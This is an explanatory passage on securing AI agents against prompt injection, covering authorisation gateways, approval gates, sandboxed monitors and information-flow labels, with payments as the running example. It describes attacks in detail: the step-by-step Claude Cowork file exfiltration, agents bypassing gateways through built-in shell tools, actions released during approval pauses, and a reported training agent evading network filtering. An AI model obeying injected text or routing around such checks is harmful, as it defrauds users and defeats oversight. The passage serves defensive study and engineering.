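The employee's token is good evidence of who logged in, but it may cover a long session with many messages. Kodathala's aiAuthZ, an open-source gateway published in July 2026, requires new proof of identity with every message the user sends. Each user has a secret key, which the user's software combines with five pieces of information to produce a signature:

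`signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, {user, session, hash of message, nonce, time})`

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a key and some data into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, and any change to the data changes the code. The *nonce* is a random number that works only once. The gateway rejects a message if its timestamp is outside a 300-second window, if the signature doesn't match, or if the nonce has appeared before. Someone who records a genuine message therefore can't send it again.

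A message that passes verification becomes the session's active message, and every tool call has to quote its identifier. The active message expires, so the agent can act only for a limited time after a person last wrote to it. The session belongs to the sender of its first verified message, so a different user can't take it over.

The gateway then applies three tests to each tool call. The user's role must permit the tool, arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients must satisfy the rules set for them, and the call must be within the rate limit. Refused calls don't count towards the limit, so an attacker can't use them to exhaust a legitimate user's allowance.

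Kodathala keeps the rules on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials, so an attacker who controls the agent can't read or change them. The same host can act as a *credential broker*. The agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway substitutes the real secret only after approving the call. Each log entry contains a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, the hash stored in the next one no longer matches. An administrator with full access could still rewrite the whole log, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere to detect this.

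This design works well against a jailbreaking user. Suppose a customer convinces the support chatbot that she is a manager and gets it to request a large refund. The gateway uses the role tied to her key, regardless of what she told the chatbot. If customers may not issue refunds above 50, it rejects the request. She has jailbroken the model but gained no new rights. In terms of Hardy's confused deputy, she can no longer use the operator's authority through the chatbot.

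An injection is different because it usually abuses the user's own authority. The employee signed the request to pay this morning's invoices, and the agent quotes that same message when it makes the fraudulent payment, so the identity checks all pass. Kodathala acknowledges that only the rules on arguments and rates then constrain the attacker. A signature also doesn't prove that users understood what they sent. The Anthropic employee who pasted in a stranger's prompt would have signed it like any other message.

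### How aiAuthZ performed

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead working agents. He ran each attack five times per model and counted it as refused only if the model never made the dangerous call. The 14 models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks without help from the gateway. The other model, Qwen3 Max, refused one of the four attacks it received before its provider cut the test short. Price was a poor predictor of refusals, since the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused only half of the attacks.

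The models attempted the dangerous call in 44 of 116 combinations of model and attack, and none succeeded with the gateway in place. Kodathala had assigned the attacker a role that couldn't use the dangerous tools, so, as he says himself, the policy was bound to block the calls. The useful result is that the outcome was the same for weak and strong models. It was also the same in a further test with instructions buried in long documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction in a short text but followed it in every longer one, and the gateway blocked the call each time.

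Signed messages helped the gateway block attacks that a simpler design missed. Of nine attacks from the same study, the full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone pretended to be the owner and asked for an action that the owner was allowed to take. Without a reliable way to identify the sender, a rule has to allow such an action for everyone or for nobody. Kodathala wrote the simpler versions himself to resemble other people's systems, so the comparison measures what each component contributes and doesn't rank competing products.

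The banking test is closest to the accounts department's problem. Kodathala tested two models on the banking part of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, with 20 combinations of task and attack in each condition. The gateway had a list of known payees. It blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments, changes to scheduled transfers and two password changes.

Kodathala credits the payee list and says that any gateway with the same list would have done as well. That seems right for the payments, but a payee list can't have stopped a password change. Signed messages didn't help here because the user and the injection shared one identity. No attack fully succeeded against either model even without a defence, so the seven blocked calls can't be counted as seven prevented thefts.

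The gateway also refused one legitimate payment to a new payee, just as the Cedar policy refused the stationery supplier. Both models' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%, which implies only about five such tasks. Under attack, Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% of its tasks without the gateway and 40% with it. Kodathala concedes that the gateway did more harm than good for a model that already resisted every attack in the test.

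All these results come from one author testing his own design on small samples. They are good evidence that the software enforces its rules, but weak evidence about how often a company's rules would be right. He also didn't compare the design with defences such as Progent on a shared benchmark.

### Classifiers at the gateway

A gateway can also run classifiers that can catch things a list of payees can't, such as hidden instructions in an email that a tool is about to return to the agent. Since June 2026, AgentCore rules can use classifier scores as conditions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The classifier gives a score from 0 to 1, and the rule compares it with a threshold.

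*I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) describes a test of a rule that forbids violent messages. The gateway blocked the same threat in Japanese three times out of four. The rule compares a score with a threshold, and that comparison is exact, but the score probably varied between attempts. A rule that checks payees against a list, by contrast, treats an unlisted payee the same way every time.

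Jinno's test policy permits everything and then forbids whatever the classifier flags. That is fine for a demonstration, but in the accounts department any fraudulent payment the classifier missed would go through. The company would do better to keep its payee rule and add the classifier as a further `forbid`. An attacker who fooled the classifier would then still need a listed payee, though there would also be more false alarms.

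AWS's rules can also withhold a tool's output after the tool has run. This is useful for `read_email`, because the gateway can stop a hostile message before the agent reads it. For `pay_invoice`, a check at that point would be too late because the bank has already moved the money.

Google offers a similar combination in Agent Gateway and its screening service, Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Model Armor can inspect both the outgoing tool call and the tool's answer. The customer chooses whether to block suspicious content or only log it.

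According to the same documentation, Model Armor doesn't inspect the lists in which MCP servers describe their tools, which is where a malicious operator would put poisoned descriptions. This integration doesn't support documents such as PDFs either, though a developer can send those to Model Armor separately. Many suppliers send their invoices as PDFs, so an accounts department that relied on the standard set-up could miss an attack hidden in an invoice.

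Even when traffic is screened, an attack may contain nothing suspicious. Kodathala ran a content-safety classifier on his eight attacks, and it missed four because they read like ordinary requests. A fraudulent `pay_invoice` call contains an account number and an amount, with no hostile wording for a classifier to find.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit combines fixed rules with pattern matching. Its tutorial, *MCP Security Gateway*, describes five checks, applied in order: a list of forbidden tools, a list of allowed tools, a search for dangerous patterns in the arguments, a limit on calls per agent, and human approval for sensitive tools. If the software hits an unexpected error, it refuses the call. But if the list of allowed tools is empty, the gateway skips that check and allows any tool that isn't forbidden, subject to the later checks, whereas an empty Cedar policy allows nothing.

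The pattern search can also block legitimate data. One of its built-in patterns blocks any 16-digit number that looks like a payment card number, so it would block a supplier's account number of that length.

The toolkit also includes a scanner that checks each tool's description for hidden instructions and stores a fingerprint of the description. If the operator later changes the description, the fingerprint no longer matches. This can help catch tools that turn malicious after approval, but a hostile operator can change what a tool does without changing its description. The scanner checks for deception, not dangerous abilities, so in the tutorial's opening example it passes a tool that openly offers to execute arbitrary shell commands.

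### The "single checkpoint"

AWS argues that moving authorisation out of the agent and its tools gives a company "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent". This is largely right for calls that reach the gateway. The model can't edit the rules, alter the employee's token or influence how the gateway compares two account numbers. It can still choose arguments that the rules permit, as in the dishonest supplier example.

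But according to the same post, enforcement covers only tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", and nothing in Cedar makes an agent program send its calls that way. If the accounts agent also had a shell and a copy of the bank credentials, an attacker could get it to pay the new account directly. Kodathala saw something similar in his tests, where models used an agent's built-in tools without going through the gateway. The gateway's log wouldn't show such a payment, because it records only calls that reach the gateway.

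## Actions that miss the gateway, and attacks on the gateway itself

The accounts agent can't pay an unlisted supplier through the gateway, but an attacker who has taken over the agent may find a way to pay, or to send data out, that bypasses the gateway. Other attackers may attack the gateway directly. The argument for gateways depends on every harmful action going through the check and on the agent being unable to change the check.

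### The agent's own tools

Many agents come with built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages. When a company connects such an agent to a gateway, the agent gains the gateway's tools but keeps its built-in ones unless someone removes them.

Kodathala connected two agent programs to his gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway. He reports this as an observation and doesn't say how often it happened. The bypass required no malfunction, because the built-in tools could also do the job. An attacker who controls the model can use them deliberately to avoid the gateway.

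Kodathala offers three remedies, listed here from what he considers the weakest to the strongest:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's | The model choosing a tool that skips the gateway | Tools that someone adds or switches back on later |
| Block every network route except the one to the gateway | Direct connections to the bank or to an attacker's server | Harm on the agent's own machine |
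| Keep credentials on the gateway | Direct calls that need the company's credentials | Actions that need no credential, or that use the attacker's |

For the first remedy, he supplies a program that scans an agent's configuration files and reports an error if overlapping tools are still enabled. He advises running it automatically whenever the configuration changes, since one check at installation would miss a tool that was re-enabled later. The accounts agent loses nothing when these tools are removed, but a coding agent is much less useful without a shell.

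For the second, the agent runs on an internal network whose only exit leads to the gateway, with none of the host's files attached, so a tool that skips the gateway has nothing to act on. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after the exercise in which an employee pasted in a stranger's prompt. The only defences it expects to hold in that situation are a network block on the outgoing data and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach. Filters can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in training had got past network filtering and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

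Keeping credentials on the gateway is the best protection for payments. The bank rejects any request without a valid login, so a direct call from the agent fails even if the company forgot to close that route. Keeping credentials on the gateway doesn't protect data nearly as well, because the agent can read files on its own machine without them, and an attacker can supply a credential for the files' destination.

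### Files that left through an approved address

An outside party showed Anthropic that this could happen in Claude Cowork. Code in Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to addresses on an approved list. One of them was the address of Anthropic's own programming interface, without which the product can't function. According to Anthropic, the attack went as follows:

1. A malicious file was in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. It held hidden instructions and an API key, a code that identifies an account, belonging to the attacker.
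2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. Claude sent those files to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The network filter saw an approved destination and let the request through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The virtual machine worked as intended, and the filter applied its rule correctly. Moving the user's credentials elsewhere wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't use them.

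Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because permitting an address permits every function available there. The address that Cowork needed for Claude's replies also accepted file uploads to any Anthropic account. Many approved services work the same way. If the accounts department permits a cloud storage provider because it keeps its files there, the attacker may well be a customer of the same provider.

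Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which intercepts traffic to its API and adds a check on the account to the existing check on the destination. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks certain headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data on the agent's behalf.

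The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The agent's code runs on the same machine, so code that gained full control of the machine could presumably alter the proxy. An ordinary injected instruction wouldn't give an attacker that much control, but the proxy is still less isolated from the agent than a gateway on another host would be.

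### A gate for every side effect

A company can't easily list every function of every address, or be sure it has found every tool. Two systems from 2026 therefore put the check below the tools, where actions reach the network or the disk.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) begins with a fault in the approval steps of agent frameworks. An agent can request several actions at once. When one needs approval, the framework pauses that action but may carry on with the others. Suppose the accounts agent asks for approval to change a supplier's details and, in the same turn, requests a payment to the new account. The payment could go out while the employee is still reading the approval request, and rejecting the change wouldn't reverse the payment.

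Khan found this fault in all five frameworks he tested that ask for approval before an action. He then ran four models on one of them, LangGraph, 300 times each. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. The count ranged from 0 for DeepSeek's model to 133 for GPT-4o. Whenever a model requested actions in the risky pattern, LangGraph let one through.

These runs used three tasks chosen to bring out the problem, so 18% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. On a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, the two models Khan tested mostly made changes one at a time, so he calls the everyday gap latent. The gap still matters under attack, because an attacker who controls the model can ask for the risky pattern. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, the models produced the pattern in 121 of 400 runs, and the refund went out during the pause in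 all 121.

His remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before it happens. A short piece of code around each tool, 22 lines in Python, submits the action and performs it only after a release. SoundGate applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that someone has rejected.
- It refuses to release the same action twice.
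- It refuses anything further from a cancelled run.

With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 ordinary runs or the 400 runs with the hidden instruction. In 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

The short piece of code protects only the tools that a developer remembers to wrap, so Khan also uses the operating system to stop the tool's process from connecting to anything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool would otherwise work normally and nobody would notice the missing check, but with this restriction it fails on its first outside connection and the developer discovers the mistake.

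The restriction covers network connections, but not shared files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine. It covers an ordinary payment request, which goes over the network. But if the accounts agent writes payments to a file in a shared folder and a banking program sends them each evening, the restriction doesn't stop them, because the agent itself makes no network connection. Khan offers an additional operating-system profile for such cases. In his test, a tool completed three kinds of local action without the profile and none with it.

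SoundGate ensures that a payment waits for a decision. It doesn't verify that the supplier's account is genuine, so someone else is responsible for making a good decision.

### Holding effects at the edge of a virtual machine

*Kairos* presents a system that confines the whole agent in a small virtual machine and puts the monitor on the host. A tool call, a shell command and a script the agent has just written all reach the monitor as file or network operations. Nobody has to wrap individual tools or modify the agent, so the design also works for closed-source agents.

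How Kairos delays a decision depends on the kind of operation:

- It puts file changes in a temporary layer that only the agent can see, and later applies or discards them.
- It holds a network request whose answer the agent doesn't need yet, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It decides at once on a request whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a web page.

Fixed rules release some effects and forbid others. A second model judges the rest, using the user's task and a record of what the agent has done. It can't override a rule that forbids an effect, and Kairos treats its failed or unreadable answers as refusals.

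On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A stricter version, which refused everything the fixed rules couldn't approve, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. In this test, the fixed rules provided most of the security, and the second model mainly let the agent complete more tasks.

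Attackers did better when they could adapt. On a related benchmark with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, an attacking model rewrote each injection over six rounds, and 8.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks involved tasks that told the agent to follow a document, which the second model took as the user's permission to do what the document said. The attacking model could see only whether an attempt had worked. An attacker who knew the design, as Kairos assumes in principle, might do better.

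None of these results tests the virtual machine. The benchmarks' tools are simulations inside one program, so the researchers sent the simulated calls directly to the part of Kairos that makes decisions. The claim that every effect passes through the monitor rests on the design and on the assumption that the virtual machine has no flaws and no unmonitored channels. The researchers did measure the real system's delay, which was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

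The real monitor also has less information than the simulated one. It receives a file path or a web request, whereas the benchmark supplied a tool's name and arguments, so some rules would be harder for a company to write. The second model, which reads text that the attacker may have written, would then make more of the decisions.

The Cowork case casts doubt on one of Kairos's assumptions. The monitor logs traffic to the model's provider but always releases it, on the grounds that the provider doesn't collude with the attacker. Anthropic didn't collude with the Cowork attacker, who only needed an account there. Unless the monitor also checks which account a request uses, the same kind of upload would apparently get through.

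### Attacks on gateway software

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that sits mainly between programs and language model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both releases contained malicious code in the gateway's own server file. The code searched for passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to a lookalike address that didn't belong to LiteLLM. FutureSearch first reported the attack to PyPI, and its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of servers managed together.

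LiteLLM's maintainers say the releases were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Kodathala cites a secondary source that says they were available for three hours and downloaded about 47,000 times. Neither account shows how many working gateways ran the code. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were not affected because the image used exact, preset versions of its components.

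The attackers didn't have to fool a model or find a mistake in anyone's policy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. As LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer understand it, three weaknesses combined:

- The build system didn't fix the scanner's version, so it ran a compromised one.
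- All the build steps shared one environment.
- That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases.

LiteLLM has since begun to separate those steps, replace the permanent credentials with short-lived ones and sign its releases so that customers can check where they came from.

Traefik responded a day after the attack by arguing that controls belong outside the agent's runtime. That is reasonable advice for a company whose agent had loaded LiteLLM as a library. However, the malicious code was in a gateway's server file, so the same attack could compromise a gateway on a separate machine. Moving the controls to a separate gateway protects them from the agent, but not from a bad release of the gateway.

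A malicious tool server can also attack the software that connects to it. JFrog (2025), a software security company, found a flaw that allowed this in mcp-remote, a proxy that connects language-model applications to remote MCP servers. If the proxy connected to an untrusted server, whoever ran that server could execute commands on the proxy's machine and take it over completely. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no exploitation when the flaw became public that July. The developers fixed it in version 0.1.16, according to GCVE's *GHSA-6xpm-ggf7-wc3p* (2025).

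The proxy carried messages without enforcing a policy, so this isn't a case of a policy gateway failing. But a gateway that connects to outside tool servers also has to handle whatever they send back. If the accounts department's agent looks up company details on a stranger's server, the gateway has to treat the server's replies as hostile, even though the request was ordinary.

### Who can change the rules

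An attacker with an administrator's password can attack the gateway without exploiting a software flaw. In Kodathala's design, the administrator issues tokens, sets the policy and exports the log. Kodathala accepts that an attacker who controls the gateway's host defeats the whole system. The gateway checks users' signatures with the same secret keys that produce them, so whoever controls it could also forge a message from any employee.

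The people who can edit the policy may be easier to reach than the gateway. The LiteLLM malware collected cloud credentials, and in many companies a cloud credential could be enough to change a gateway's rules. Another agent might also be able to change them. Suppose a company keeps its payment policy in a code repository, and software installs every change automatically. An attacker who takes over a coding agent with write access to that repository can add a payee for the accounts agent and receive the payment, even though neither agent can log in to the gateway.

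The company can deny every agent's account permission to edit the rules, and can require a second person to approve any change that loosens them. That person has to read the change itself, not the coding agent's summary of it.

Approvals need similar protection. SoundGate accepts a decision only if it carries a signature made with a secret key, and it rejected the forged decisions in Khan's tests. It can't detect when an approver has lost the key or been deceived.

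### Failing open and failing closed

A gateway can crash, lose its network connection or run out of disk space. If it *fails open*, the agent's actions go ahead without a check. If it *fails closed*, they stop until it recovers.

SoundGate fails closed. In Khan's tests, the code around each tool refused to act when the gate had never started or when he killed it partway through a session. After a restart, the gate still recognised an action it had released before the crash and refused to release it again. If its stored record is damaged anywhere except the last entry, the gate won't start until an operator repairs the record. That prevents it from losing track of a cancelled run, but a disk fault can therefore stop all the work that depends on the gate.

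The accounts department should accept this, because paying an invoice late usually costs less than a fraudulent payment, and an employee can still log in to the bank and pay an urgent bill by hand. The choice is harder when doing nothing is dangerous, for example if an agent has to shut off a leaking pump. A company could let that one action through during an outage and block the rest.

Failing open also lets attackers switch off the check by overloading the gateway. If the gateway fails closed, overloading it only stops work, though staff may respond to a long outage by disabling the check themselves.

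Some failures are easy to miss because everything appears to keep working. Kodathala warns about companies that run several copies of his gateway without a shared record of the nonces that signed messages have already used. Each copy would accept a message that another had already accepted, while the company believed it was protected against such reuse.

### Many credentials in one place

Moving credentials from the agents to the gateway leaves less to steal from each agent but more to steal from the gateway. Suppose a company has ten agents on separate machines, each with one credential, and each machine has a 2% chance of a theft in a given year. The company loses an average of 0.2 credentials a year. If it moves all ten credentials to a gateway with the same 2% chance of a theft, the average loss stays the same, but a single theft now takes all ten.

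Moving credentials to the gateway reduces the average loss only if the gateway is harder to break into than a typical agent's machine. It should be, because the gateway doesn't run code at the request of a model that reads strangers' emails. But losing ten credentials together can be much worse than losing them one at a time, since the attacker may be able to combine them. Narrower credentials help. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a token with limited rights for one session, and can cancel that token without cancelling the user's own login. A company can also run several gateways with a few credentials each.

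Defenders of gateways reply that a small component people can audit is easier to protect than a language model. SoundGate provides good evidence for this. Khan proved mathematically that its four rules hold in a model of the decision logic. He then compared the real program with that model over 12 million random operations and found no differences. He also sent the running gate 180,000 malformed messages, none of which made it release an action. The work exposed bugs he could fix, including one that could have released the same action twice. Nobody can offer comparable evidence for a language model's decisions.

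Khan's proofs cover only the decision logic. He lists what his gate still depends on, including the compiler, the operating system and the disk. A proof about the genuine LiteLLM code would not have protected its customers, because the attackers gave them different code. A commercial gateway with classifiers, credential exchange and an administrator's website is also far larger than the part that Khan verified.

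Size may not be the best guide to reliability either. At Anthropic, the virtual-machine software and other widely used isolation tools have been dependable, while the network proxy that the company wrote itself failed. The isolation tools had been through years of attacks, which most agent gateways are too new to have experienced.

Even so, a fraudster who sends false invoices will find the gateway much harder to take over than the accounts agent. Hidden text in an email may be enough to take over the agent, but it won't corrupt a software release or reveal an administrator's password. Some attackers can do those things, and a gateway with many credentials will attract them. Its owners can at least fix a software flaw once they know about it. Installing version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote removed the flaw that JFrog had found, but no update has yet ensured that a model never follows a stranger's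 instructions.

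## Telling the attacker's request from the user's

One of this morning's emails comes from a supplier that the company has paid for years. Hidden text in it tells the accounts agent to pay 9,500 to the supplier's usual account, although the company owes nothing. The agent sends the gateway this request:

`{"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"payee": "ACCT-2260", "amount": 9500}}`

The account is on the company's list and the amount is below 10,000, so the gateway allows the payment. Even if the supplier is dishonest or a fraudster controls its bank account, the request is identical to the one the agent would send for a genuine invoice of 9,500. A rule that checks only the tool and its arguments has to treat the two payments alike. The employee's token doesn't distinguish them either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system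 without establishing which actions are authorised.

An attacker's request differs from the user's in how it came about, so the main solution is to record where each piece of data came from and let the rules use that record.

### Labels on data

Computer scientists have worked on this since the 1970s under the name *information-flow control*. Software attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs copy and combine it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds:

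- An *integrity* label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Data is untrusted if an outsider could have influenced it.
- A *confidentiality* label marks data as public or secret.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter of their labels, so combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. A label that records untrusted influence is often called a *taint label*.

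*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) bases two rules on these labels. A *consequential* tool call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. This confidentiality rule can use a finer label that lists the permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list, an email that draws on both may go only to Ben and Carla.

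The confidentiality rule limits what an attacker can learn, but it wouldn't stop a payment. For that the company needs the integrity rule. Suppose its software labels the employee's messages and the supplier register as trusted, and emails as untrusted:

| What the employee typed | Where the payee and amount came from | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay 9,500 to ACCT-2260" | The employee's message | Trusted | Allow |
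| "Summarise this morning's emails" | Hidden text in an email | Untrusted | Refuse |
| "Pay this morning's invoices" | A genuine invoice | Untrusted | Refuse |
| "Pay this morning's invoices" | Hidden text in an email | Untrusted | Refuse |

The labels correctly separate two identical tool calls when the employee typed the payment in one case and asked only for a summary in the other. But when the employee asks the agent to do its actual job, the rule blocks the genuine invoice along with the fraudulent one.

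An account number can be untrusted even when it comes from the register. Costa and colleagues give a tool's result the strictest label found among the choice of tool, its arguments and the data it reads. If the agent finds a supplier's name in an email and looks it up, the register returns a genuine account number, but the number is labelled untrusted because whoever wrote the email chose which supplier to look up. That label is correct here because the attacker wants a payment to a genuine account.

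Labels become much less precise once data enters a language model. A model mixes everything in its input, and software can't trace exactly which part produced a given word of the output. The safe course is to give the output the strictest label of anything the model has read. Under that rule, every tool call the accounts agent makes after opening one email is untrusted, even a payment that the employee typed out in full.

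Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code one instruction at a time. Following TechSpot's description, it would handle a payment like this:

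1. A *privileged* model receives the employee's request, but no emails. It writes a short program in a cut-down version of Python.
2. The interpreter starts to run the program and fetches the email into a variable.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the email and returns the details the program needs. It has no tools and no memory.
4. The interpreter records that those details came from an untrusted email, and passes the label on to anything the program derives from them.
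5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In simplified form, the program for one invoice might be:

```
email   = get_last_email()
invoice = ask_quarantined("payee and amount", email)
pay_invoice(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
```

Hidden text in the email can influence what the quarantined model returns, but by then the program already exists, so the text can't add a second payment or make the agent forward the email to a stranger. It can still change the payee and the amount. The interpreter has marked both as untrusted, so a policy can stop the payment at the program's last line.

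Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. No injection of the kinds CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but CaMeL processed about 2.8 times as much input text as the undefended agent and produced 2.7 times as much output. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, complained of "alarmingly little progress" over the previous two and a half years and called CaMeL an exception.

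Seven percentage points is a small loss for that much protection, but the loss will be larger for some kinds of work than for others. A plan written in advance works well for a request to fetch three emails and send them to a colleague, but much less well for "do what this document asks", because the privileged model would have to read the document to know which tools to call.

### FIDES: showing the model only what it needs

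FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can choose each action after the previous one finishes. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only a name such as `#read_emails_0.body`. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also query a quarantined model about the contents, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable.

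Sometimes the main model needs information from the email before it can continue. Suppose the employee says, "If there's a meeting request in my inbox, put it in the calendar." The main model queries the quarantined model about whether there is such a request and restricts the answer to yes or no. Software enforces the restriction, so text hidden in the email can make the answer wrong but can't pass on an instruction to pay someone. FIDES includes this limit in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email and still reject free text from it.

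Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, by now an old model. The ordinary agent without any rules carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. FIDES with its rules switched off carried out 21, because nothing stopped the model from opening the variables. With the rules on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against FIDES, and none against the ordinary agent either. The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding the text mostly let the agent get more work done under them. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

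| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the four groups weighted equally, FIDES completed about 50% of its tasks and the unprotected agent about 84%. Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest. That seems generous, though a better model narrows the gap. With o1, which reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

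The banking results matter most to the accounts department. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the rule then blocks the payment, as the designers intended. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

The perfect security score is also partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out which fields an outsider can influence.

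In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It never opened the payment's description, which was labelled untrusted. It judged by the amount, which was labelled trusted, and changed the password without breaking any rule. But the sender normally chooses the amount of a payment, so at a real bank an outsider might be able to trigger the password change.

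### A monitor that checks the history of a request

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE that leaves the agent's own design alone. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one may have influenced another. Before each action it checks a policy written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. This example is meant to stop leaks:

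```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event, however long the chain. The last line denies any tainted action that carries a secret and sends data outside the company. Two more rules, similar to those for taint, define what counts as carrying a secret.

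An agent whose prompt told it not to leak data sent the secret to the attacker in all five trials. With a rule of this kind in place, it never sent the secret, and it still completed a harmless version of the task in all five trials.

The graph errs on the side of caution. It links each of the model's replies to everything in the model's input, so one email taints all later actions. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote further rules that examine individual arguments. The central one is:

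```
Deny(a) :- IsSink(a), Tainted(a), DestValue(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

Here `IsSink` picks out calls that can send something to a destination, and `DestValue` finds the destination. A destination is `Anchored` if it appears in the user's request or in records the operator maintains. Another rule requires the user to have asked for that kind of action.

A payment to the unlisted account ACCT-9902 would fail this test. The payment of 9,500 to ACCT-2260 would pass, because the account is on the register and the employee asked for payments. FIDES's stricter rule would block that payment, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice.

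Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. In all three conditions below, the agent program also reminded the model of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
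| Rules on individual arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

In this comparison, FIDES's rules ran on an ordinary agent that couldn't hide text in variables, so the 33.2% isn't a fair measure of FIDES as a whole. The comparison still shows how much work a company can recover by checking individual arguments instead of the whole conversation.

In runs without the reminder, the argument rules let through an attack similar to the 9,500 payment. The user wanted the highest-rated hotel in Paris below a price limit for certain dates. The attacker's text told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the user had asked for a booking, but no rule checked the price or the rating. The booking went through in three of 4,745 attacked runs.

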